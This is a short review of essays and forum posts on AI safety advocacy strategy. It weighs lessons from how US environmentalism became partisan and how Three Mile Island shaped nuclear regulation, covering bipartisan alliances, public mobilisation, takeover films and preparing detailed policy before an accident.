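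AI Impacts studied how environmentalism became a partisan issue in the United States, and it mainly advises movements to build alliances in both parties, even after a divide appears. By 1995, a fight over an energy tax had already helped Republicans campaign against environmental policy, but only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change, so environmentalists might still have won allies at the others. The article also advises movements to avoid taking positions on unrelated issues, since each one drives away some people who agree about the main problem.

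An essay on Three Mile Island puts more weight on allies. Its author observes that anti-nuclear movements did well in the United States, Finland and Germany, where they belonged to wider coalitions, but not in France, where they were isolated. The author suggests working with people concerned about algorithmic bias and unemployment, but warns that this could make AI safety look left-wing. *Go Mobilize* offers less hope of an alliance with AI ethics groups. Another forum writer would stop advocating to the left and concentrate on Republicans, contrary to AI Impacts' advice to keep working with both sides.

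They also disagree about whether to rouse the public at all. One commenter thinks that advocacy usually brings bad reasoning with it, and that environmental policy might have been better, and more favorable to nuclear power, if the public had found the subject boring and officials had handled it quietly. The essay on Three Mile Island argues that major laws are unlikely until a visible accident frightens people. It suggests making realistic films about an AI takeover before such an accident happens, because *The China Syndrome* influenced how Americans understood Three Mile Island. Such films might well work, but they could also set off the kind of availability cascade that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

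The essay's most useful advice is to prepare detailed policies before an accident happens. After Three Mile Island, Congress and the president had public support for change, but the reformed regulator often failed to inspect plants and lacked the technical knowledge to say what the plants should fix. The essay credits the industry's own safety efforts with doing more than the regulator did. It is based on about 50 hours of research and stresses that it covers a single case. AI Impacts stresses the same limit in its work on environmentalism.
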